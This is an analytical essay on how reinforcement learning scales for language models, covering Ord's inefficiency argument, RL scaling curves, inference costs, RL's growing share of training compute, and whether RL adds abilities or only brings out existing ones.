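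Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, worked out in *Bits per sample* how the lesson depends on the model's chance $p$ of being right. His example is a question with a one-token answer. A model that learns the correct answer gets the first quantity below, and a model that learns only whether it passed gets at most the second:

$$-\log_2 p \qquad\text{and}\qquad -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

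If a model has a $p = 1/2$ chance of answering a question correctly, seeing the correct answer and being told whether its own answer was right each provide one bit of information. At $p = 1/1000$, the correct answer provides about 10 bits and the verdict only 0.011 on average, because the model almost certainly failed and could have predicted that.

In the earlier example, the model correctly writes a function to sort dates in 4 of 16 attempts. With $p = 1/4$, each verdict carries 0.81 bits, so the 16 verdicts carry 13 bits. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model writes 160,000 tokens to get those 13 bits. The same number of tokens in pretraining would offer about 480,000 bits, or 37,000 times as many. With attempts of a million tokens, which Ord thinks is a reasonable guess for the longest tasks o3 could do, pretraining would offer 3.7 million times as many bits per token.

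Patel adds that RL does well over only a small part of a model's improvement. Pass-or-fail feedback beats being told the answer only when $p$ is above one half, and he expects each tenfold improvement in the pass rate to take about the same amount of compute. A model that starts by guessing among 100,000 tokens needs five such improvements, and going from one half to certainty would take only 6% of the total compute. His argument explains why developers don't start RL from an untrained model. Today's models begin RL with pass rates far above those of random guessing, on tasks that developers choose because the model can sometimes do them.

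This theory doesn't fully explain the shallow slope in Ord's charts. The commenter who guessed the lower ratios pointed out that a constant inefficiency moves a line on a logarithmic chart to the right without making it flatter. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same improvement, increasing RL compute tenfold would still help as much as increasing pretraining compute tenfold. The slope is shallow only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on.

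Ord agreed that his explanation was not quite right and suggested a fix. DeepSeek-R1's responses grew steadily during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If response length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute rises with the square of that number. Then 100x more compute allows only 10x more steps, which halves the slope. This could account for a factor of two in the ratio between RL and pretraining, but his argument needs a factor of three.

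Some of the flattening may also be avoidable. The commenter noted that developers could limit the length of responses, and that early RL had probably reused too small a set of tasks because adding compute was cheaper than adding data. As compute gets more expensive, companies will have a stronger reason to buy new tasks, and capability should again rise somewhat faster with added compute.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of their value. Ord acknowledged this, contrasting the knowledge that one has failed a task with the exact wording of a hasty comment on the internet. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops the point further, arguing that most of what a model learns in pretraining is irrelevant to any particular task, while the reward in RL concerns only the task. This would explain why RL can produce strong gains within ten training steps,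 which would be almost impossible in pretraining.

The post also notes that training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts works less well than RL, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information, as in RL, is which attempts passed.

A few bits of well-targeted information are enough only when the model can already almost do the task. RL cannot teach a language from scratch this way. If that is right, how much RL improves a model should depend heavily on its pretraining, which researchers have since tested directly.

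### Ceilings and steepness

Ord had to read slopes off a company's charts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran their own experiments, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept back 1,000 of the problems and tested the model on them every 100 steps. The pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of compute $C$ followed an S-shaped curve:

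$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The exponent $B$, which Khatri and colleagues treat as a measure of efficiency, sets how steeply the curve climbs. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes $81^{1/B}$ times as much compute, which is 9x if $B$ is 2 and 81x if $B$ is 1.

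The paper's best test of the formula was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual curve for pretraining, fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

Khatri and colleagues then compared design choices in shorter runs and combined the best ones in a recipe called ScaleRL. Some choices raised the ceiling, and others only helped the model approach it sooner:

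| Change | Ceiling | Speed of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Not the main effect |
| A different loss function, CISPO in place of DAPO | Much higher | $B$ of 2.01 against 1.77 in the full recipe |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| More problems in each batch | Higher | Slower at first |
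| Writing new rollouts without waiting for each update to finish | About the same | Much faster |
| A larger model | Much higher | Passed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute |

These effects overlap. When the researchers removed one component at a time from the full recipe, the ceiling usually stayed about the same and only efficiency fell. For example, the more precise arithmetic fixed a numerical problem, but that problem mattered much less once they also changed the loss function. A company that already has a good recipe should expect a smaller gain from any one of these changes than the table shows.

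These curves are more discouraging than Ord's for someone who hopes to make progress by adding compute alone. With $B$ near 2, a model makes most of its gain within one tenfold increase in compute, and soon afterwards more compute adds almost nothing. If Ord's line is the middle of an S-curve running from 0% to 100%, it would have a $B$ of only 0.3 and keep rising for much longer. OpenAI's charts start from much smaller amounts of RL, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI may also have added new tasks and allowed longer responses as it trained, while Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the problems fixed. If it did, its line includes the benefit of better training as well as more training.

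The study's results for better methods are more encouraging. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) uses them to argue that Ord's slope is not a fixed property of RL, because ScaleRL's performance climbed more than twice as steeply as that of GRPO, the group-comparison method that DeepSeek used. By Ord's arithmetic, raising a score from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. Doubling the slope would cut that to 100 times, the same increase that inference needs.

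Epoch AI cautions that these runs used far less compute than o1 and o3, so the comparison is only suggestive. It also notes that RL was a small part of OpenAI's costs when it trained those models, so the company had little need to use that compute efficiently, which left room for improvement. Epoch AI thinks developers have probably steepened the slope since then, largely with better and more varied tasks.

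### Stronger base models gain more from RL

Khatri and colleagues started each comparison from a fixed base model, so they could not show how pretraining changes the gains from RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both pretraining and RL. Doing this with large language models would have cost too much, so they trained small models, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to play chess.

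The models first learned to predict moves in human games. They then learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally practised on chess puzzles by RL, with a reward only for a completely correct solution. From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, Shen and colleagues derived a joint scaling law:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\bigl(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

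Here $L$ is the model's error at predicting moves after pretraining, $N$ its number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The function $f$ gives the score at that reference amount, and $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

Models that predicted human moves better after pretraining reached higher scores with the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more games also gained more from each further tenfold increase in RL. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model, which they trained on mathematical text and tested at 14 stages of pretraining. This is early evidence from small models, but it fits the idea that RL works best when the model is already close to solving the task.

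Ord's exchange rate can't be a constant, because the same amount of RL adds more capability to a larger base model. Some of the improvement that people credit to RL therefore comes from better pretraining. This dependence weakens Ord's pessimistic case as long as companies keep improving their base models, and strengthens it if pretraining stalls.

Shen and colleagues then used their law to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget. The best share for RL rose with the size of the budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. That may look inconsistent with Ord's million-to-one figure, but it isn't. Suppose the total gain is $a \log P + b \log R$, where $P$ is pretraining compute and $R$ is RL compute. The best share for RL is then

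$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth a third as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, so $b = a/3$ and the best share of training compute to spend on RL is 25%. The close match with the chess result is probably partly luck, but a company that accepts Ord's estimate can still sensibly spend that share on RL. An extra dollar achieves more in a stage that has received little so far, which is why each dollar spent on RL brought such large gains at first.

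Shen and colleagues used a straight line because most of their runs were too short to show a ceiling. In practice, it is hard to tell a straight line from the lower part of an S-curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both to the first 200 steps of RL on a model with 14 billion parameters, and both fitted almost perfectly. Training then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but the scores of a run trained on mathematics and code began to level off on several benchmarks and on average, so the straight line increasingly overestimated them.

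The forecasts worked well for mathematics, which the model was trained on, but were less reliable for coding and planning. So a company can predict the effect of the next doubling of RL compute fairly well for tasks in its training set, but much less well for other tasks. When Cheng and Khatri and their colleagues extended runs to check their curves, they went to two to three times the compute they had used for fitting. Ord's chain extrapolates by a factor of a million. He may be right about the direction, but nobody has tested the curve anywhere near that far.

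### Who pays for longer answers

Ord's second argument would matter even if better algorithms doubled the slope of RL. He thinks RL helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of long chains of thought. When he compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that he took to be its base, the reasoning model did only slightly better at the same response length. Most of its advantage came from responses about 30 times as long. A company pays for training once, but for longer responses every time someone uses the model.

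A commenter on the original post objected that Ord had compared RL and inference on the part of the curve where both still improve performance. The commenter argued that extra thinking eventually stops helping, and that RL raises the level at which that happens. For example, GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 when both use a great deal of inference. The commenter asked whether xAI could really match Grok 4's performance by letting the pre-RL version think for 100 times as long.

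This objection limits Ord's rule considerably. If a model can't do a task however long it thinks, no amount of inference can substitute for the RL that makes the task possible. Epoch AI agreed that RL had made many of METR's tasks possible, but also agreed with Ord that these tasks usually need long and expensive responses.

Ord replied that he had never denied this effect, and that his point was the cost of using it. He also accepted that one sentence in his conclusion, about companies losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence, sounded stronger than he intended. His main claim was that increases in compute would drive AI progress less than they had before. He expected progress to slow, but said this also depended on other factors, such as whether AI could speed up its own development.

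The commenter expected customers to pay, because longer tasks are worth more, but Ord doubted that most would. He pointed out that many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI. If another GPT-sized improvement needed 1,000 times as much inference, the equivalent price would be $1,000 a day, and he thought most people would stop at around $10. He found much higher prices more plausible for work such as coding, though he was sceptical there too.

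The cost of reaching a given capability also falls quickly. Epoch AI estimated that it drops very roughly 5–10x a year, as chips improve, smaller models catch up with larger ones, and models learn to reason in fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by only about 3x in eight months, or about 5x a year.

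Ord had allowed for falling prices, but at only about 3x a year. At his rate, a capability that is 100 times too expensive becomes affordable in four years, and at Epoch AI's rate in two or three. That delay matters a lot to a company planning its next product but less to the overall pace of progress, unless each new model raises costs by more than falling prices can offset. Epoch AI warned that its rate may be too optimistic, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

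In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) questioned whether rising inference costs are a problem. Models use more compute partly because they now do larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. He argued for tracking the cost of the AI as a fraction of the cost of a human doing the same work.

Suppose a person charges $100 an hour, and a model can do a one-hour task for $5. If the next model does an eight-hour task for $40, inference spending per task has risen 8x, but the AI still costs 5% as much as the person. Companies could repeat that improvement many times. If the eight-hour task instead costs $400, the AI costs 50% as much as the person, and another step like this would make it more expensive than the person. Greenblatt would call only the second case inference scaling.

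Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind. He expected costs to rise in proportion to task length up to some point, after which extra compute would help much less. On tasks that are easy to check, he suggested that doubling the time horizon might then take 8 times as much inference. At that rate, going from one hour to eight hours, which is three doublings, would raise the cost 512x, while the cost of a human doing the work would rise only 8x. But he drew his charts with invented data, so they show what to measure but not how much of each kind of progress there had been.

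Ord thought Greenblatt was right to distinguish harmless from harmful inference growth, but doubted that he had drawn the line in exactly the right place. In METR's data on cost and time horizon, cheap runs did even better than Greenblatt assumed, with the horizon growing perhaps as the fifth power of compute. But newer OpenAI models were not always cheaper than older ones at a given horizon. Ord had also noticed that a model could be better overall yet cost more per hour of human work at its most cost-effective point.

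Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show how a model does when someone stops it early, not the best it can do on a given budget, since a model that isn't told about the early cutoff may leave an essential step until the end. Ord accepted this. A reader on Redwood Research's blog suggested checking whether inference costs are doubling faster than time horizons. A fair check would need runs in which the model is told its budget at the start and is set up to use it well.

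## How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning

Progress can be fast while RL compute is growing quickly, even if each tenfold increase adds only a modest gain. OpenAI released o3 about four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much RL compute. Total training compute was growing about 4x a year, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI argued that RL compute could not keep growing this fast for long, because it would soon take up the whole training budget.

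### Catching up with the rest of the budget

Growing 10x every four months means growing 1,000x a year. Suppose RL starts at $1/G$ of the compute in the largest training runs, which are themselves growing 4x a year. RL catches up after $t$ months, where

$$10^{t/4} = G \times 4^{t/12}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t \approx 5\log_{10} G$$

Each factor of ten in the starting gap therefore takes about five months to close. You allowed for a tenfold increase every three to five months, which gives these times in months:

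| Starting gap | 10x every 3 months | 10x every 4 months | 10x every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3.5 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 100x | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 1,000x | 11 | 15 | 20 |

OpenAI had not published how much compute o1's RL took, so You used DeepSeek-R1, which had similar benchmark scores, as a stand-in. Ege Erdil had estimated that R1's RL took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). The largest training runs used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the starting gap was about 170x. That gap would take 11 months to close, and You expected RL to catch up by 2026.

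Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point in January 2025. He wrote that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains", and that companies were rushing to raise RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. Going from $1 million to $100 million takes two tenfold increases, and reaching $1 billion takes three.

After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total compute budget. At Ord's conversion rate, 10x more RL compute is equivalent to 3.3 months of ordinary progress. RL compute would then add about ten months of progress a year while it was catching up, and two months a year afterwards. Progress would seem to accelerate during the catch-up period even if RL methods did not improve.

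Josh You cautioned that companies might run out of suitable problems before they run out of compute, which would end the growth in reinforcement learning compute earlier. But progress could stay fast after that growth slows if better data and algorithms have caused most of the improvement in reasoning models.

### What each tenfold increase costs

If RL compute is a fraction $x$ of pretraining compute, then multiplying RL by $k$ while leaving pretraining alone multiplies the total by

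$$\frac{1 + kx}{1 + x}$$

| RL as a share of pretraining | Total compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 1.001 to 1.01 | 1.01x |
| 1% to 10% | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 10% to 100% | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8x |
| 100% to 1,000% | 2 to 11 | 5.5x |

Raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases a company's total training compute by 9%, which is hardly noticeable in a large training budget. Once RL and pretraining use equal compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A company whose compute budget grows 4x a year would need 15 months to reach that total, and would have to use all of the growth for RL.

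Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also predicts that tripling post-training compute (all training after pretraining, including RL) would soon be like tripling the whole compute budget, so post-training could not keep growing at its recent rate for much more than a year. This slightly overstates how suddenly the limit arrives. When RL and pretraining use equal compute, tripling RL compute only doubles the total. The total comes close to tripling only when RL uses many times more compute than pretraining.

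RL's share of training compute can also rise because pretraining shrinks. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training gives equal performance on top of only $20 million of pretraining. Post-training spending rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining spending, even though the company spends no more on RL. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI took advantage of this with GPT-5, which very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

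### Disclosures and estimates

| Date | Model | RL relative to pretraining | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% of GPU time (all post-training) | Company |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 20% of FLOP, but probably under 1% | Outside estimates |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | Share unknown; 10x as much RL as o1 | Company |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | About 100%, in unstated units | Company |
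| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% of cost (all post-training) | Company |
| Early 2026 | Composer 1.5 | Over 100% (all post-training) | Company |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | Nearly 600% (all post-training) | Second-hand estimate |

The earliest figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training. However, V3 learned some of its reasoning from models in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours presumably exclude the compute used to train those models. Josh You estimated that RL took less than 1% of pretraining compute for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, but both had first trained on the outputs of other companies' reasoning models. A low share may therefore only mean that the RL compute went into training another model.

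The 20% estimate for R1 is probably much too high. Erdil assumed that the model generated about two trillion tokens during RL, but the settings in *DeepSeek-R1* imply far fewer for the run that applied RL directly to the base model. That run had 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or 5.3 million rollouts. Rollouts averaged about 9,000 tokens by the end, and even if all of them had been that long, the total would be 48 billion tokens. That is about a fortieth of Erdil's figure and would lower the share to about 0.5%. The released model went through further RL, but those stages would have had to be dozens of times larger than this run to make up the difference.

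If o1's RL training used equally little compute, the starting gap was about 40 times wider than You assumed, and RL needed about eight more months to catch up. That would move his forecast from around late 2025 to the second half of 2026.

A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) argued that too little post-training compute was holding open models back on hard tasks, and reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If that means the cost of pretraining V3, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, over 50 times what DeepSeek used to post-train V3. That would be growth of 10x every seven months, slower than OpenAI's. The budget covered several RL runs, because DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then used their outputs to train the general model.

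### Grok 4 and Composer

In July 2025, xAI became the first prominent company to claim that it used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times as much compute as before. A chart at the launch showed equal amounts of compute for Grok 4's RL, Grok 4's pretraining and Grok 3's pretraining. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) reported that xAI's spending on RL and pretraining was equal.

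Palazzolo noted in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that the tenfold increase was relative to Grok 3. If pretraining stayed the same, Grok 3's RL must have used about 10% as much compute as its pretraining. xAI therefore went from 10% to 100% in one step, which multiplied its total training compute by about 1.8. Another tenfold increase in RL would have multiplied the total by 5.5. xAI's chart appeared two months after You wrote that he expected leading companies to reach this point within about a year.

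xAI also said that it had made training six times as compute-efficient. If all of that applied to RL, on top of a tenfold increase in raw compute, Grok 4 received the equivalent of up to 60 times as much RL as Grok 3. This was the scale-up in which Greenblatt saw no jump. The xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba went further and said that the model had received ten times as much RL compute as any rival, according to R&D World. He had no obvious way to know what OpenAI or Anthropic had spent.

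Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it scaled RL 20x on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining. If most of that post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL compute must have been above 5% of its pretraining compute. Cursor also reports that performance on its internal coding benchmark kept improving, with the largest gains on hard tasks.

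Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, repeats an estimate that Cursor's post-training used 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, or almost six times as much as the base model. Even if the estimate is right, it is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic would do, because Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor gets that pretraining for free, so RL can make up most of its own spending long before that would make sense for a company that pays for both stages.

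### Operations and GPU time

Writing for Redwood Research in May 2025, Greenblatt made a much higher-sounding guess that o3's RL run used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, with room for around 30x more. But he was measuring GPU time, and a GPU performs far fewer operations in an hour of RL than in an hour of pretraining.

In pretraining, a GPU can process all the tokens of a passage in parallel, because the text already exists. In RL, the model has to write each rollout one token at a time, so much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves 15–35% of a chip's theoretical maximum. For RL, it assumes 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. With middle values from these ranges, a chip does between two and seven times as many operations in an hour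 of pretraining as in an hour of RL.

This explains most of the apparent disagreement over o3. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as fast, so the run was equivalent to about 19 million H100-hours. The same number of H100-hours spent on RL, at 5–20% of the chips' maximum throughput, would amount to between $3 \times 10^{24}$ and $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Multiplying Erdil's figure for R1 by ten gives $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is inside that range.

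The two approaches give different estimates if R1's RL compute was as small as DeepSeek's settings imply, because ten times that amount is only about $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. In that case, either o1 used far more RL compute than R1, which is plausible because OpenAI has many more chips, or Greenblatt's guess was too high. OpenAI's tenfold ratio doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Grok 4's RL compute also depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or GPU time. A commenter on Greenblatt's August post estimated that equal GPU time means about four times as many FLOP in pretraining as in RL. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's total at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If xAI's parity between pretraining and RL is in FLOP, RL received half of that, or $2.5 \times 10^{26}$. If it is in GPU time, RL received about $10^{26}$. GPU time is the right measure for the cost arithmetic, since companies pay for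 chips by the hour, but FLOP is better for judging how much training the model got.

### Was there really 30x of room?

Enough chips existed for an RL run 30 times the size of o3's, which by Greenblatt's guess would take about 570 million H100-hours. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. With roughly 800,000, the midpoint of that growth, the run would have used every chip for a month. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, December 2025) found that one site could do more than 20 such runs a month, so it could have done 30 in about six weeks.

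But no company uses all its compute for one training run. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, compared with 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. OpenAI also used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers.

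If final training runs kept the same share of research spending, they used about 5% of OpenAI's chips. At the mid-2025 level, an RL run 30 times the size of o3's would have occupied all of those chips for about a year and a half. OpenAI could have moved chips from experiments to final runs, but it needed the experiments to make larger RL runs work. Even doubling the share of compute in final runs would add only as much as six months of growth at 4x a year. So in practice, OpenAI could probably have scaled RL by much less than 30x beyond o3 in 2025, and You's limit would have started to take effect earlier than OpenAI's total number of chips suggests.

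### Why companies moved compute into RL

A company that moves compute from pretraining to RL presumably expects the next dollar to achieve more there. Under the earlier formula for the total gain, $a \log P + b \log R$, with $P$ and $R$ now standing for spending on pretraining and RL, an extra dollar of RL is worth

$$\frac{b}{a} \times \frac{P}{R}$$

times as much as a dollar of pretraining. With Ord's ratio of one third for $b/a$, the next dollar achieves about 33 times as much in RL when RL is 1% of pretraining, 3.3 times as much at 10%, and only a third as much at parity. The rush into RL in 2025 is therefore compatible with Ord being right about its poor returns, while xAI's decision to go to parity makes sense only if it was more optimistic than he was, or made a mistake.

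Greenblatt thought o3 probably used GPT-4.1 as its base, which wasn't much better than GPT-4o, the base of o1. GPT-5 didn't seem to have a substantially better base either, and he took this as some evidence that OpenAI considered the returns to further pretraining weak.

There are other good explanations. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was short of time, because Anthropic's models were beating it at coding and people had expected GPT-5 since 2023. RL experiments are slower and more expensive on a large model, so a smaller one was easier to improve quickly. A very large pretraining run was also a poor use of scarce chips. Epoch's Josh You told Transformer that $10^{27}$ FLOP would have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible".

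Serving very large models to customers was another obstacle. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt's April 2026 account of where AI companies stood, argued that the common eight-chip servers did not have enough memory to run such models efficiently. Systems that could do so became available from late 2025. A company might have waited for those systems even if it expected good returns from pretraining, so how companies divided their compute in 2025 is only weak evidence that pretraining was no longer worthwhile.

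### The return to larger pretraining runs in 2026

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel still described AI companies as "laser focused on scaling compute for RL" in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. By April, Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, expected training compute to increase substantially that year. He thought the increase would probably go mostly to pretraining and would bring large returns. He also thought larger or better pretraining was a major reason for the improvement in two new models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Spud.

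The compute figures for these models are guesses. Greenblatt first put Mythos at about $10^{27}$ FLOP, based on Anthropic's total supply of chips, and then lowered that to perhaps $5 \times 10^{26}$. A commenter calculated $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ by assuming the equivalent of 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their maximum speed. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives the same figure for Mythos 5 and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That figure may well come from the commenter's calculation, so it adds little independent support.

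Runs of this size would be large but not surprising. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, argues that $10^{27}$ FLOP is roughly what the long-run trend predicts. Epoch AI measures that trend at about 5x a year since 2020. If training compute grew at that rate from Grok 4 in July 2025, it would reach about $1.7 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by April 2026, above all of these guesses. Pretraining seems to have resumed its usual growth after a pause, as Epoch AI had predicted for OpenAI the previous September.

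The timing fits the idea that returns had evened out. Some companies had already made the cheap tenfold increases in RL compute, and any further increase had to compete with pretraining for the same money. However, better hardware for large models arrived at about the same time and could have produced the same shift.

Cursor's case is easier to interpret because the company had already passed parity. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, announces that Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. After doing extensive RL on other developers' base models, Cursor decided to put compute into a better base model.

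A company can reduce RL's share of training compute for a while and still get more out of RL, because better pretraining can make RL more effective. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the model's pretraining error improved its performance after RL, which agrees with Shen and colleagues' chess experiments. Greenblatt also expected better pretraining to increase the gains from RL moderately.

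Mythos complicates the case for RL as the main source of faster progress. Anthropic described a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6, and Greenblatt put the improvement at about eight months of progress. If he was right about the cause, pretraining, which many people had thought was nearly exhausted, contributed a great deal to one of the largest jumps of early 2026. Anthropic also kept doing RL, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the improvement came from each.

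Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in late 2026 spending on compute was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. If each dollar buys about 1.35x as much computation every year, as Greenblatt assumed, OpenAI's compute grows about 4x a year. If RL keeps a fixed share of that compute, RL compute will take 20 months to grow tenfold, five times as long as the step from o1 to o3. The computing power of all AI chips sold was growing only 2.5x a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. AI companies' compute can grow faster than the chip supply only while their share of that supply keeps rising.

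## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Better pretraining increases what RL can achieve. One explanation, which researchers call the elicitation hypothesis, is that RL mostly makes a base model's occasional successes more frequent. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, RL can reward that success, and with enough training the model may solve the problem every time. Further training on that problem then adds nothing, and problems the base model never solves provide no successes to reward. If the hypothesis is right, pretraining limits the gains from RL, no matter how much compute or how many environments a company buys.

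### Success over many attempts

To test the hypothesis, researchers let a model try each problem many times, before and after RL. They measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Drawing only $k$ attempts would give a noisy result, so they draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no correct attempt. In the earlier example, the model wrote the date function correctly in 4 of 16 attempts, so its pass@1 is 25% and its pass@4 is 1 − 495/1,820, or 73%.

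RL can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the model attempts each of them 1,024 times before RL and again afterwards:

| | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem (256 correct, then 922) | 25% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Harder problem (10 correct, then 1) | 1% | 0.1% | 94% | 25% |
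| Average | 13% | 45% | 97% | 63% |

Average accuracy has more than tripled, but the old model would do better for anyone who can make 256 attempts and check them.

### The case for a ceiling

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions that other groups had released, drawing between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem on most mathematics benchmarks. The RL versions solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. Coding and visual problems gave similar results.

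They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
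| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, most of the gain came in the first 150 steps and most of the loss came later.

The RL models also solved few problems that the base model couldn't. On the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Distilled models, which are trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, did better than the base model at every $k$. So the small models could still gain abilities that RL wasn't adding.

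Later work on short RL runs also suggests that RL brings out existing abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RL changed which answers a model gave without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

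### Lucky guesses and leaked problems

A base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

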